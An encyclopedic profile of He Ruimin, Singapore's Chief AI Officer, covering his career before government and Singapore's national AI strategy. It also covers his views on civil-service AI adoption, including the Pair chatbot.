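# He Ruimin: Career and Work as Singapore's Chief AI Officer

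## Career before the AI post: navy, trade ministry, Grab and a software company

He Ruimin is a Singaporean economist, former naval officer and former technology executive, best known as Singapore's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, the government post responsible for developing and carrying out the national AI strategy. By October 2023 he was also Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer, and that month the UN Secretary-General named him to an advisory body on AI. His family name is He, which comes first in Chinese usage and last in Western usage. Official documents use both orders. SCAI's *HE Ruimin* (2023), a profile from the government-run Singapore Conference on AI, puts the family name first, while SCAI's *Ruimin HE* (2025), from a later meeting of the same conference, puts it last.

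Most public information about his earlier career comes from two short biographies. The more reliable one is his entry in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The other appears in nearly identical wording on several sites, and these pages therefore count as one source. They include HSMAI Asia Pacific's *Dr He Ruimin CEO of Entend.ai*, a profile from a hotel-industry association, and Coursalytics' *He Ruimin*, a listing in a directory of executive courses that credits the text to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, where he taught. A second Coursalytics listing, *Ruimin He*, adds a list of positions with years and is the only source of dates for most of them.

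### Scholarships and MIT

On 4 August 2000, Singapore's president presented He Ruimin with a President's Scholarship to read electrical and electronics engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Speech by President S R Nathan at the Presentation Ceremony*, Nathan (2000) also named Denise Wong Huiwen, who was to read law at Cambridge, and Aaron Beng Yao Cheng, who was going to Yale, as recipients.

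The President's Scholarship is the most prestigious undergraduate award in Singapore. It carries no money, so recipients generally pair it with another government scholarship. In return they accept a bond, which legally obliges them to work in public service after graduating, usually for four to six years. Some scholars leave early, which Singaporeans call bond-breaking, and the practice was controversial in 2000. Nathan mentioned it in the speech and told the new scholars that the public expected integrity and a sense of duty from them as well as brilliance.

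Dr He's second award was a Singapore Armed Forces scholarship, which largely explains why he served in the navy before becoming an economist. According to the defence ministry's *Fact Sheet* (MINDEF, 2014), the armed forces give their overseas scholarship to service personnel who have done well in their studies and in the officer cadet course. After university, the scholars return to the forces and rotate through a series of appointments that prepare them for the highest posts. The ministry counted 298 recipients between 1971 and mid-2014.

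He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical science and engineering and a doctorate in economics at MIT. MIT dates his doctoral thesis to 2004, so he finished both degrees within about four years of the ceremony, which is less time than an economics doctorate alone usually takes.

He Ruimin's thesis, *Essays on the political economy of development*, consists of four separate essays. His advisers were Abhijit Banerjee, a development economist, and James Snyder, who works on elections and legislatures.

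The first essay models corruption between officials and merchants. A merchant who makes a corrupt deal with an official can later expose the official. *Guanxi*, the Chinese term for personal connections, removes that risk, so officials favour their friends, and merchants cultivate friendships before they need them. Supervisors, in turn, demand bribes from the officials. Some of the results are counterintuitive. Shrinking the bureaucracy might increase corruption, short-term policies can do harm in the long term, and the mere belief that supervisors are corrupt reduces corruption between officials and merchants. These results are deduced from the model, and the abstract mentions no data for them.

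The second essay proposes an explanation for the political bandwagon effect, the tendency of voters to swing behind the likely winner. In its model, investors risk losing their assets whenever the ruling party changes. Voters therefore have a reason to inflate the expected winner's majority, because a party that looks popular also looks likely to survive the next election, which reassures investors. Investors in the model recognise that the majority is inflated, but voters still over-vote for the favourite. Dr He reported initial empirical support.

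The fourth essay, written with Snyder and Stephen Ansolabehere, is about what voters want when they vote on reapportionment, the redistribution of legislative seats among districts. The three economists argued that voters want more weight for their own district, but also for people elsewhere who share their preferences on public spending, since those people in effect represent them too. They used ballot results from California as evidence.

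The third essay, written with Banerjee, is the closest to Dr He's best-known publication. His UN biography mentions papers in journals "such as the American Economic Review" but gives no titles. The paper that fits is *The World Bank of the Future* (Banerjee and He, 2003), which fills six pages of the journal's May 2003 issue, the proceedings of the American Economic Association's annual meeting that January. The next item in the issue is a panel discussion on the same theme, *The Future of the IMF and World Bank* (Fischer, Meltzer and colleagues, 2003). Dr He co-wrote this short conference paper in a leading journal less than three years after leaving Singapore for his first degree.

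Banerjee and Dr He asked what the World Bank was still for, now that poor countries could borrow from large private capital markets. They accepted emergency relief as worthwhile but argued that the Bank could do more than that to reduce poverty. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, *The World Bank of the future* (2003), prima facie evidence suggested that the Bank was not particularly effective at dealing with countries that default, or at picking countries, projects and ideas likely to succeed. The thesis essay extended the inquiry to the Asian Development Bank and found "no evidence of great effectiveness" in either institution, a weaker finding than proof that their lending failed. The essay also discussed why aid agencies resist basing policy on evidence and argued that they could do so.

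Banerjee and Dr He returned to the subject in a book chapter called "Making Aid Work". Banerjee became the leading advocate of testing aid projects by controlled experiment, as doctors test drugs, and shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. An article in Boston Review granted that experiments would help but warned that what works in one set of villages may not work in another. Sachs, in *Trials and Tribulations*, objected that the means of ending extreme poverty are already largely known. Dr He, who had gone into government service, took no visible part in that later dispute.

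### The trade ministry and the navy

The short biographies list the navy before the trade ministry, but the dates on Coursalytics show that he worked at the ministry before returning to naval command. None of the profiles gives dates for his work between 2004 and 2009.

According to that list, Dr He worked at the Ministry of Trade and Industry in 2009 and 2010 as a research economist in the economics division and as deputy director for foreign economic policy, the side of the ministry that deals with trade relations. He was a member of the Administrative Service, the generalist corps that supplies most of Singapore's top civil servants. Its members move between ministries every few years, so they tend to learn how the whole government works before they specialise, if they do. The United Nations biography says only that he held "management positions" at the ministry. There is no record of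 what he worked on there, or of which trade talks, if any, he was involved in.

He then commanded RSS Valour in 2012 and 2013. A profile on HSMAI Asia Pacific says he commanded two missile corvettes, which are small warships armed with guided missiles, but no account gives the other ship's name or when he commanded it. Valour belonged to the Victory class, which served the navy for more than thirty years and, according to MINDEF (2026), pioneered the use of unmanned systems at sea with a small drone called the ScanEagle. The ministry's remarks marked the launch of a new ship also named Valour; Dr He commanded the old one.

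From 2013 to 2014 he worked ashore, heading the navy's budget and force plans branch and its strategy office. Force planning means deciding many years ahead which ships and crews a navy will need and what it can afford, so it requires economics as well as naval knowledge. He reached the rank of lieutenant-colonel; Singapore's navy uses army titles for officers below admiral.

Moving from warships to government technology is less unusual in Singapore than elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Chuen Hong Lew* describes how Lew captained another missile corvette, RSS Vengeance, rose to Chief of Navy and then took a senior post in digital government. Ng Chee Khern, who headed the government's digital arm when it created the technology post described below, appears among past armed forces scholars in MINDEF's *Recipients of The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) Scholarship*. Unlike them, Dr He worked in private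 business along the way.

### Grab, 2015 to 2018

Dr He was chief adviser to the chief executive of Grab from 2015 to 2018. (Coursalytics also lists a consultancy for the Ministry of National Development in 2015, without details.) Grab, a Southeast Asian technology company, started in 2012 as a taxi-hailing app, according to its overview on the recruitment site GradConnection. By the middle of his time there, it operated in seven countries and, according to Grab (2017), combined its transport services with its own mobile payment system, GrabPay. *Anthony Tan*, the World Economic Forum's profile of the chief executive Dr He advised, describes Grab's later growth into a wider range of services, including food delivery and finance.

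His title at Grab was adviser, but he also ran teams. According to the United Nations account, he oversaw economics, analytics, growth and safety. According to the profile on the HSMAI Asia Pacific site, he led the analytics, economics, transport, growth and strategy teams. The lists may differ because his duties changed over three years.

A ride-hailing company depends on this kind of work because it has to predict where passengers will want cars and how many drivers will be nearby. A bad forecast means long waits for passengers or idle drivers. Grab's *Using Data & Technology To Drive S.E.A Forward*, a set of company slides, describes some of what its analysts did. They forecast demand and supply, worked on shortening arrival times and studied how groups of drivers behaved. The slides do not credit work to individuals, so they cannot show his own contribution.

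Grab later recruited regularly from the senior ranks of the public sector. finews.asia's *Grab Nabs Ex-GIC Chief Economist* reports that the company hired the former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. It also reports that Lionel Yeo, a former head of the Singapore Tourism Board, joined as an adviser to the chief executive, much the same role as Dr He's.

### Entend.ai and teaching

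After Grab, he ran his own start-up, Entend.ai, and the HSMAI Asia Pacific profile names him as its chief executive. The company's software let people analyse data and automate routine tasks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Software of this kind translates a plain sentence into steps a computer can carry out, so an office worker can get a figure from a database without writing a query or asking a specialist. Entend.ai's clients included hotels, pharmaceutical companies, start-ups and statutory boards, which are Singapore government agencies set up by their own acts of parliament.

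It is unclear how large the company grew or what became of it. Coursalytics lists him in 2019 as chief executive of Cues.sg, which may be an earlier name for the same company, a sister company or a separate venture. The United Nations biography names neither firm, but says that he has "personally developed multiple revenue-generating software applications". Taken at face value, this means he built products himself as well as managing the people who built them.

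He taught during much of this period. According to Coursalytics, he was an adjunct assistant professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School, a graduate school of public policy in Singapore, from 2015 to 2019, overlapping with his time at Grab. He also taught at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan and at the Civil Service College, which trains Singapore's public officials.

According to the same list, he returned to government in 2020 as senior adviser to the Ministry of Communications and Information. No other source confirms that appointment, but it is consistent with his later career.

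### The offices he later joined

That ministry has been called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) since 8 July 2024. Its minister in September 2026 was Josephine Teo, according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026). The SCAI profile of April 2025 places the Chief AI Officer post in MDDI.

The Smart Nation group is the part of Singapore's central government that plans national digitalisation and digital government. The government formed it in May 2017 under the Prime Minister's Office as the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group, and its name and ministry have since changed. It consisted of a planning office, which chose the main projects and pushed ministries to digitise, and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), a statutory board set up in October 2016 that builds and runs digital services for the public sector.

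Under this division of labour, no single official spoke for the government's engineers across all its agencies, so on 1 November 2018 the group created the post of Government Chief Digital Technology Officer. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's announcement, *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer* (2018), the holder heads the government's information and communications engineering profession and advises the government on digital technology. He also leads the development of its digital infrastructure and technical talent, and oversees shared platforms so that agencies can pool resources and their systems can work together. He reports to the group's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant.

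The first Chief Digital Technology Officer was Chan Cheow Hoe, who remained deputy chief executive of GovTech and so worked on both policy and engineering. Dr He's second title was Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer.

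## The Chief AI Officer post and the national AI strategy

Dr He held both government posts by 26 October 2023, when the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) listed him with both titles. No known source gives a start date for either post or shows who announced the appointments. If Coursalytics is right that he returned to government as a ministry adviser in 2020, he took up both posts between then and October 2023.

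The two jobs were in different offices. An April 2024 copy of the Singapore Government Directory's *Government Chief Digital Technology Officers' Office* page lists him as deputy to Chan Cheow Hoe in the Smart Nation group's planning office, which was then under the Prime Minister's Office. The directory's *National AI Group* page lists him first, as Chief AI Officer, in the team that coordinates AI policy across government, industry and research. That page uses the ministry's old name, so it probably dates from before July 2024. By January 2025 both posts were in MDDI, according to the contributors' note in *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), an interview in the Civil Service College's ETHOS.

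He was still Chief AI Officer in November 2026, when the directory's page for the National AI Group listed him first, with the title Government Chief AI Officer.

It is less clear whether he is still Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer. SCAI's April 2025 profile omits the title, but short biographies often leave things out. A later directory page for the chief digital technology officer's office names neither a deputy nor a chief. GovTech (2025) listed Goh Wei Boon as the chief among an event's speakers, so Dr He's absence from the page is not evidence that he left.

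### What the office does

According to SCAI's 2023 profile, the Chief AI Officer leads an effort by many organisations to meet Singapore's strategic aims for AI. Most of the work is coordination. Dr He told ETHOS that his colleagues were "conveners and enablers" who solved problems common to many projects and brought people together. Caixin nonetheless called him an "AI czar" in the headline of *Everyone Should Have a Say in Making the Rules for AI* (2024), its report on a speech he gave in Shanghai.

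The National AI Group does much of this work. MDDI's recruitment notice *DD/SAD/AD/SM (Policy and Strategy), National AI Group* describes the duties of the group's policy staff. They study how technical, economic and geopolitical changes affect Singapore, and propose responses. They track whether existing programmes are working and try to keep different agencies' AI projects consistent. They also help to obtain and allocate money and manpower for the strategy, which gives the group some leverage over agencies it does not run. The directory shows separate teams for policy and strategy, industry and government, each with its own director.

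The group belongs to the Smart Nation group, which, according to the recruitment notice, is part of the Prime Minister's Office and administered by MDDI. Dr He is therefore an official in Josephine Teo's ministry. Ministers present the strategy to the public. Lawrence Wong launched it in 2023, when he was deputy prime minister, and Teo announced the 2026 update and signed its foreword.

Running GovTech's products is a different job from the Chief AI Officer's. GovTech (2023) described itself as the "implementing agency" of the Smart Nation group, and its products include a tool that helps the police find and block scam websites. GovTech's *Our team* lists Chang Sau Sheong, a deputy chief executive, as responsible for government digital products. In the ETHOS interview, Dr He described a similar division, in which GovTech's AI specialists provided technical depth and the National AI Group's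 government team supported individual projects.

The two sides sometimes share a leader. iTnews Asia's *Chan Cheow Hoe takes up advisory role in EDB* reports that Chan worked on both sides until he gave up his GovTech job. By 2025, Goh was both chief digital technology officer and GovTech's chief executive. No known source mentions Dr He holding a post at GovTech.

He also does not run AI Singapore, a national research and training programme that MDDI backs together with the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation. The programme has its own executive chairman. Christian Wolfrum took over that post in July 2026, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026).

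### From the first strategy to NAIS 2.0

Singapore published its first national AI strategy in November 2019, before Dr He returned to government. Global Government Forum's *Singapore AI strategy signals launch of dedicated unit* (2019) reports that the strategy allocated S$500 million to nine priority sectors, including healthcare, education and finance. It also created a National AI Office to set the agenda and bring researchers, companies and agencies together on projects. The strategy aimed to make Singapore a global leader in developing and using AI by 2030.

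NAIS 2.0 followed on 4 December 2023, with the vision "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), in AGORA's unofficial copy, sets two goals. The first, "Excellence", is to develop a few areas in which Singapore is very good at AI, and the second, "Empowerment", is to enable people, businesses and communities to use AI with confidence and judgement. The government planned 15 actions over three to five years and grouped them under ten "enablers", the conditions it thought AI needed to flourish.

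The table below compares the 2023 actions listed in EDB's *Singapore updates AI strategy with aim to contribute globally valuable breakthroughs* with the priorities in MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). "Compute" is the processing power that AI systems need, most of which comes from specialised chips.

| Enabler | Main actions, December 2023 | Priority, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
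| Industry | AI centres of excellence in companies; more support for start-ups | "AI Missions" in four sectors; wider use by ordinary firms |
| Government | More productive public services | AI as a routine part of public-sector work |
| Research | A new national research plan, concentrated on chosen fields | Basic research, applied research and training together |
| Talent | Attract leading researchers; reach 15,000 AI practitioners | Train people who know both AI and their own field |
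| Capabilities | More AI in businesses; training designed for each sector | AI literacy for all ages and jobs; help with changing jobs |
| Placemaking (now Ecosystem Integration) | A physical site for the AI community | Closer links among AI groups at home and abroad |
| Compute | More high-performance computing | More efficient AI; enough compute within sustainability goals |
| Data | Privacy-enhancing technologies; government data for public-good uses | Suitable data for the Missions, with safeguards |
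| Trusted Environment | Suitable regulation; better security | Continued governance, more testing and public confidence |
| Leader in Thought and Action | Become a trusted international partner | Become a hub for exchange and partnerships |

In its 2023 plans, the government chose three initial research themes: AI that reasons, AI that uses fewer resources and AI that people can trust. A dedicated team would look for leading researchers abroad and offer them flexible terms, such as part-time posts shared between a university and a company. The government would also consider a "data concierge" inside the public service and would support methods that let organisations use data without exposing the people it describes.

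Other actions were vaguer. Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good*, the official one-page summary, gives a number for only one of the 15, a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, people whose job is to build and operate AI systems. This meant more than tripling the workforce from about 4,500, the starting figure in EDB's article. For most of the other actions, the government promised to "strengthen", "intensify" or "explore", so it is hard to say when they are complete.

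Many people contributed to the strategy. In July 2023, 27 AI professionals with links to Singapore flew home to advise on it, according to the Singapore government's full text of the 2026 update. Dr He's office was responsible for developing the strategy, but there is no record of which parts were his ideas.

### Dr He's explanation of the change

In the January 2025 ETHOS interview, Dr He gave two reasons for replacing the first strategy, one of which was social. He said Singapore already had good examples of AI, including automated immigration clearance at Changi Airport, strong university research and serious use of AI at Singapore Airlines and Grab, his former employer. But these were strengths of particular institutions, and he thought the skills and the right attitude now had to spread through society. Citizens should be able to use chatbots with "confidence and discernment", and small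 firms should be able to improve their daily work with AI software. He linked this to the goals of excellence and empowerment.

The other reason was technical. One person with a laptop can build a program that recognises handwriting, he said, but generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, needs specialised chips, worldwide data sets, companies that make large language models and developers who turn those models into useful products. No single ministry or firm in Singapore controls all of these, so the government had to coordinate more and think about the whole system.

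Andrea Phua, a senior director in the National AI Group who was interviewed with him, put more weight on the social reason. She concluded that AI was no longer a subject only for technologists when her young nephew generated an AI picture while playing at home. She added that companies had led the recent advances because they had the money, data and staff, so a small country had to draw on abilities outside government.

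Dr He's technical argument is persuasive, but it makes the two strategies sound more different than they were. In 2019 the National AI Office already had the task of bringing industry, research and government together. The first strategy gave money to chosen sectors. The larger change was that the second also covers the chips, data, skills and rules that every sector shares. Dr He said in the same interview that a severe shortage of AI chips had eased within half a year and that simple trained models could now run on a laptop. Phua said owning chips did not create value in itself, and that the government had worked with Google to give organisations a place to experiment instead of negotiating large chip contracts.

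He also said that most public policy can improve a little at a time, but that with AI "if you do 80%, nothing happens", and the benefits appear suddenly once talent, data, computing power and useful applications come together. This would explain why NAIS 2.0 works on ten enablers at once. He offered no evidence for the 80% figure, which is probably a figure of speech. If he is right, the strategy is also hard to judge halfway through, because poor early results could mean either that it is failing or that the last elements are not yet in place.

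### Progress by May 2026

Teo announced the update on 20 May 2026, about two and a half years into the plan. She later described it as a "double click" rather than a system reboot (MDDI, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore*, 2026). The update kept the vision and the ten enablers but renamed one of the enablers.

The Singapore government reported clear progress in industry, where more than 70 companies had set up AI centres of excellence and five accelerator programmes had supported 165 start-ups. A centre for manufacturing, which opened in September 2024, had helped nearly 30 firms. One of them, Sunningdale, developed a defect-inspection system, and early trials suggested it could save more than $150,000 a year for each product. A second sectoral centre, for construction and building management, opened only in February 2026.

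The planned AI site is partly in place. The government first tried a co-working space called Lorong AI, which hosted more than 150 events in its first year and drew over 4,000 attendees. A larger AI park, Kampong AI, was still a plan in May 2026.

The update is disappointing on the only numerical target, 15,000 AI practitioners. It reports "good momentum" and describes several training schemes but gives no current total, so outsiders cannot tell whether Singapore is on course.

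Between 2023 and 2024, the share of small and medium-sized enterprises using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5%, and the share of larger firms rose from 44.0% to 62.5%. Adoption grew proportionally faster among small firms, but the gap between the two groups widened from about 40 percentage points to 48, and roughly six in seven small firms still did not use AI. These figures matter for Dr He's argument that AI skills must reach small firms as well as the leading companies. They were more than a year old when the update appeared, so the position in 2026 may be better.

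The government also warned that most businesses and workers adopting AI "remain in the experimentation phase", and that relatively few had seen returns across a whole enterprise. It cited a 2025 report by the consultancy McKinsey. The passage is about AI's economic effects in general, not Singapore's firms specifically, though the government clearly thinks the problem applies at home. It fears "K-shaped" outcomes, in which a small group of companies, workers and countries pulls ahead while the rest struggle to keep up.

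The government has responded with several new programmes. Over three years, it plans to help 10,000 enterprises make AI part of their normal operations, 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual" and 40,000 technology professionals improve their skills. An AI-bilingual accountant, for example, would know accountancy thoroughly and enough about AI to change how the work is done. The government said the biggest shift in its thinking on talent since 2023 was recognising the value of such people. Dr He had made a related point in the ETHOS interview when he said that important uses of AI in government would require domain knowledge as well as technical skill.

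These targets are easier to check than most of the 2023 actions, but they count participants. The industry plans set no matching target for productivity or profit, so the government could meet all three targets while many firms gained little.

Research and computing are also getting more money. The government committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and training from 2025 to 2030. Amazon's cloud division is due to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029. MDDI agreed with Dr He's earlier assessment that access to chips had improved since the shortages of 2023, but described future supply as uncertain.

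### The National AI Council

The government set up the National AI Council in February 2026, with Wong, by then prime minister, as its chair. According to Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy*, the Council is meant to provide strategic direction and drive the national AI agenda. Ministers had previously supervised this area through a committee that oversaw the whole Smart Nation group, according to a politician's 2022 profile in GovTech's *Opening Address*. The new Council deals only with AI.

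Its main instruments are the national AI Missions, which Wong announced in his 2026 budget. They cover advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare, sectors that together made up around 40% of Singapore's economy in 2025. Each Mission is meant to change a whole sector. In finance, the government wants AI to help fight financial crime and improve cross-border payments. In connectivity, it wants AI to help the airport and port handle more traffic with limited space and staff. The healthcare Mission includes support for clinical decisions and better use of hospital resources.

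The Council adds a level of political direction over Dr He's office, above the ministry. The National AI Group still carries out NAIS 2.0. Its staff now also work with the Council to support the Missions, according to MDDI's recruitment notice. The official descriptions of Dr He's job date from 2023 and 2025, so it is unclear whether he sits on the Council or whether his formal duties have changed.

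The practical difference is probably authority. Hospitals, ports and banks answer to other ministries and regulators, and a coordinating office in MDDI can offer them funds, advice and introductions but cannot order them to change how they work. If two ministries disagree over sharing data for a Mission, the prime minister can settle it.

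## His case for AI in the civil service

Dr He gave the fullest account of his views on the government's own use of AI in the January 2025 ETHOS interview with Andrea Phua, which labels each answer with the speaker's name. The two mostly agree, though Phua talks more about attitudes inside the service and Dr He more about what an AI project needs in order to work.

### Faster paperwork and redesigned services

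Dr He thought the easy gains would come from automating slow, routine work, such as transcribing meetings, drafting replies to customers and finding information an agency already holds. His examples also included a program that a team at a government hackathon had built to identify birds from their chirps, which helps with environmental impact assessments.

He expected much larger gains if the government redesigned its policies, processes and workflows. He tells companies to imagine how a new competitor without their old systems would organise itself, and he wanted officials to think the same way about how people deal with the government. For example, a drafting tool helps an officer write to a business licence applicant sooner, but a redesign might make the letter unnecessary because the agencies involved would already have shared their information.

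Phua thought AI could make it easier to share experienced officers' knowledge, much of which has never been written down. She also thought it could reveal problems before anyone had defined them, whereas officials usually start with a problem and then look for data. Dr He, however, wanted to start with a well-defined problem and then find a good solution, which "may or may not involve technology".

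### Security and the making of Pair

Officials who use the latest apps at home often find their office computers frustrating. Dr He sympathised, but said that making a computer connected to the internet, able to do everything and completely secure were "fundamentally contradictory" aims. He said that newer government laptops had narrowed the gap, and that agencies could begin with small experiments or allow some apps on less secure systems instead of waiting for a full solution.

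His example was Pair, the government's chatbot. A team of five built it at the January 2023 hackathon of Open Government Products, an experimental software team inside the government. According to Open Government Products' *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good*, it began as an add-on for Microsoft Word and later became a chat tool. Cities Today reported that Moses Soh, who presented it at the hackathon, said officials spend much of their time writing and language models could speed this up.

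Officers could not paste government documents into the public version of ChatGPT, because the text would leave the government's control. The team therefore built Pair, which Dr He called a "wrapper", a program with its own interface that passes requests to another company's model. Pair ran on the government's commercial cloud and reached OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for large organisations.

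Dr He said only that Microsoft and OpenAI "facilitated the process". In *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT* (2023), Janil Puthucheary, then the minister in charge of GovTech, told Parliament that the government had an agreement with Azure OpenAI to keep its information confidential. Civil servants would still write highly sensitive documents themselves and remain responsible for anything Pair helped them produce. Phua described a similar rule in the interview: "if you come up with it or you submit it, you own it".

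The model providers keep no logs of what officers type, according to Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI*. The Smart Nation group's planning office, where Dr He held his second post, approved Pair for documents up to "Restricted \ Sensitive Normal". By contrast, officers may use tools like ChatGPT only with public data, according to GovTech. There is no record that Dr He helped approve or build Pair.

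Pair's launch followed the pattern he recommends. Open Government Products tested it with seven agencies and then with 5,000 officers between April and June 2023, and opened it to all public officers the next quarter. Some officers work on computers cut off from the internet, so the team also made a version that answers by email. About 1,100 people were using that version by March 2024.

### How much officers use it

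Figures for Pair are hard to compare because some count everyone who has ever signed up and others count only active users. In September 2024, it had more than 60,000 registered users but only about 20,000 in a typical week, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Pairing with AI for Public Sector Impact in Singapore* (UNDP, 2024). By May 2025, about a third of public officers, or more than 50,000 people, used it regularly (Teo, 2025, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at SCS Gala Dinner*). That November, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that about 80% of the 150,000 officers had tried it.

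*Pair*, a quarterly report card from Open Government Products, has the most detailed figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Pair had 94,559 monthly users, about 63% of the public service. This was 4% fewer than in the previous quarter, so growth may be levelling off. The monthly cost per active user rose by $3.01, to $10.40, mainly because of higher infrastructure costs.

The team estimates that Pair saves officers 1.51 million hours a month, or about 16 hours for each active user. That is a lot for a chatbot, and the estimate comes from the people who make it. But even if it is ten times too high, Pair saves each user more than an hour and a half a month for about ten dollars, which is still cheap.

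It is less clear what officers do with the time and how much their work has changed. Open Government Products itself says most officers use AI only for basic tasks like search and rewriting. It now wants Pair to show officers how others in the same role use AI, so that more officers apply it to their main work.

### Teaching officers who are not engineers

Singapore teaches some economics to public officers who are not economists and do not work in economic agencies. Dr He argued that if technology is going to matter as much as economics, the service should teach non-engineers the basics of technology too. He cared less about particular tools than about a habit of solving problems with technology, which he thought would grow as officers became familiar with it.

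Phua was warier of formal training. She said officials tend to think that learning a skill means taking a vendor's course and getting a certificate, when excellent material already exists and partnerships could teach them as much. She also warned that seniority is a disadvantage in this field, because junior officers who can code notice changes first.

The government has since moved towards Dr He's position. In October 2025, nine months after the interview, it made an AI literacy course compulsory for all public officers. Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), an article on the ruling party's site, reports that a new Institute of Digital Government will teach digital, data and design skills to more than 150,000 officers. No source credits him with either measure.

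AI has also changed which basics are worth teaching. Lau (2026) says in *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* that GovTech officers can now build and launch working prototypes without writing code. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that the government increasingly expects staff without engineering backgrounds to propose and design ways to automate their own work. Most officers therefore have less need to program, but Dr He's emphasis on problems over tools remains relevant because they still have to describe a problem precisely and recognise a bad answer.

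### AI Wednesdays

Dr He also wanted people working on AI to meet often, because the field moves too quickly for each agency to follow alone. In the interview, he described AI Wednesdays as a weekly meeting where technologists from across the government share what they are working on. According to ETHOS's *Generating Momentum for AI Adoption in the Public Service* (2025), the National AI Group's government team started the series as an informal gathering where developers could work side by side. Other officers had a separate online session every two weeks, where they discussed failures as well as successes.

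The talks are fairly technical. In early 2025, at a session listed in Lorong AI's *AI Wednesdays*, a GovTech data scientist explained how his team had trained a Southeast Asian language model to avoid toxic language in Singlish, the local form of English. In the slide deck *Navigating the Digital Frontier*, Sim (2025), a senior MDDI official, puts average attendance at more than 70.

Lorong AI, the co-working space, runs the meetings, and many of the speakers now come from companies. A 2026 session, *The One About Agentic Workflows (ft. OCBC AI Lab)*, covered AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A data scientist from the bank OCBC explained how agents handle customers' appeals over bonus interest, and an official from the Infocomm Media Development Authority presented the agency's new governance framework for agents.

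### The question about regulatory capture

This closeness to industry worries some civil servants. Phua recalled telling a group of junior policymakers about the government's work with Google and suggesting that similar partnerships could help in other policy areas. Their first question was how the government deals with regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to oversee.

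She took the question as a sign of an "us versus them mentality" that makes officials want a sharp line between government and business. She replied that in digital matters, companies are as willing to cooperate and learn as the government is, or ought to be. She thought the service needed to develop its skill in dealing with outsiders. Dr He did not address capture in the interview, but he called openness to working with industry a defining feature of Singapore.

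Phua's reply doesn't really answer the question. A company that wants government contracts or favourable rules has good reason to be a willing partner, so its willingness is weak evidence about the risk. Phua could have offered more reassurance by explaining who checks the officials who both work with a company and help write the rules it must follow.

Pair does offer some reassurance about the narrower problem of depending on one supplier. Its developers connected it to Google's models as well as OpenAI's in 2023 and moved it to Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Being able to change suppliers helps the government as a customer, but it does not protect the government's independence when it regulates those companies.

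### Small trials and sudden payoffs

Dr He's advice to start small is hard to reconcile with his view that an AI project 80% complete achieves nothing. If a project needs every ingredient in place before it achieves anything, a small trial should usually fail.

One way to reconcile the two is to treat trials as a means of learning what is missing. Dr He said that common tools such as Pair make officers more comfortable with AI and help the government start thinking early about what comes next. On this view, a trial can be worthwhile even if it saves no time. ETHOS's *AI in the Public Service* (2025), from the same issue of the journal, similarly advises starting small, expecting some failures and learning from them.

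His colleagues in the National AI Group instead compare AI adoption to a flywheel, which keeps turning once it has gathered speed. Officers use a tool and report its faults, developers improve it, and more officers take it up. Each round brings some benefit, even before everything needed is in place. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, a government poll had found more than 40 possible uses in over 20 agencies.

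Pair fits the flywheel account better. It had over 11,000 users within two months of its trial launch, according to Open Government Products, and kept improving after that. But five people could finish it quickly because the government already had a commercial cloud and skilled engineers, and Microsoft could supply the model. GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* also argues that Singapore built shared systems before it spread AI across agencies.

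The all-or-nothing account probably holds for ambitious projects but not for simple ones. A chatbot that summarises documents is useful on its first day, but a service that decides which benefits a family can receive is not much use until several agencies share accurate data and someone has settled who is responsible for mistakes. Dr He came close to this distinction when he said that different projects need quite different ingredients, but he did not make it when he stated the 80% rule.

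### Evidence of redesigned services

The best example of the redesign he wanted is at Changi Airport, where travellers can clear immigration by facial recognition, which removes the step of showing a passport instead of speeding it up. According to Sim's slides, the change cut the average clearance time from 25 seconds to 10, and more than 1.5 million travellers used the system in its first three months. The system works at a single checkpoint, so it is simpler to change than a service that several agencies share.

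Nurses at KK Women's and Children's Hospital have changed their own work on a smaller scale. They used to search the intranet for a document, calculate each child's drug dose by hand and check it again. Now they enter the child's weight in an online tool, which gives the dose in seconds and marks it in red if it is too high, according to GovInsider's *What happens when you give frontline workers a government AI platform*. The tool also includes a chatbot for questions about ward rules, but the dose calculator may not need AI.

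AI could bring a bigger change to cybersecurity, where GovTech is developing a tool that would attack some 2,000 government systems to find their weaknesses. Such a test can take a couple of months by hand, so agencies cannot repeat it often. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said automation would allow continuous testing, according to a Straits Times report carried by The Star.

Most other published results are about doing existing work faster. Roy Choudhury, in *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*, reports that AI lets staff at some government call centres handle 40% more calls. Mahzam (2026), in *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam's Speech at Microsoft Public Sector Solutions Day*, says a transcription tool saves medical social workers 36 minutes per conversation. SmartCompose, which GovTech built after talks with the housing board, drafts officers' replies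 to emails from the public. These gains are useful, but they are the kind Dr He called low-hanging fruit.

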